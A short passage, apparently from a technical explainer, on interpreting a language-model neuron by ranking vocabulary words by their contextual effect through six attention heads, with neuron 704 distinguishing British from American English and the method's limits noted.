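Sorting the vocabulary by c_j shows which surrounding words push a neuron up or down. For neuron 704, words such as "UK", "favour" and "centre" push one way, while "Texas", "color" and "center" push the other, so the neuron seems to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Gibson selected at least 100 neurons that were especially sensitive to context and found that their sorted word lists tended to have a recognisable theme. The neurons didn't need to have fired on the calibration text.

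Because the lists cover the whole vocabulary, they avoid the problem of judging a neuron from a few strong examples. But they describe only the input that arrives through these six heads. Neuron 704 also receives input from the current token and the other heads, so it could have other meanings that Gibson's method doesn't reveal. The approximation is less reliable for unusual texts such as computer code, where the totals for some heads are far from their normal values.
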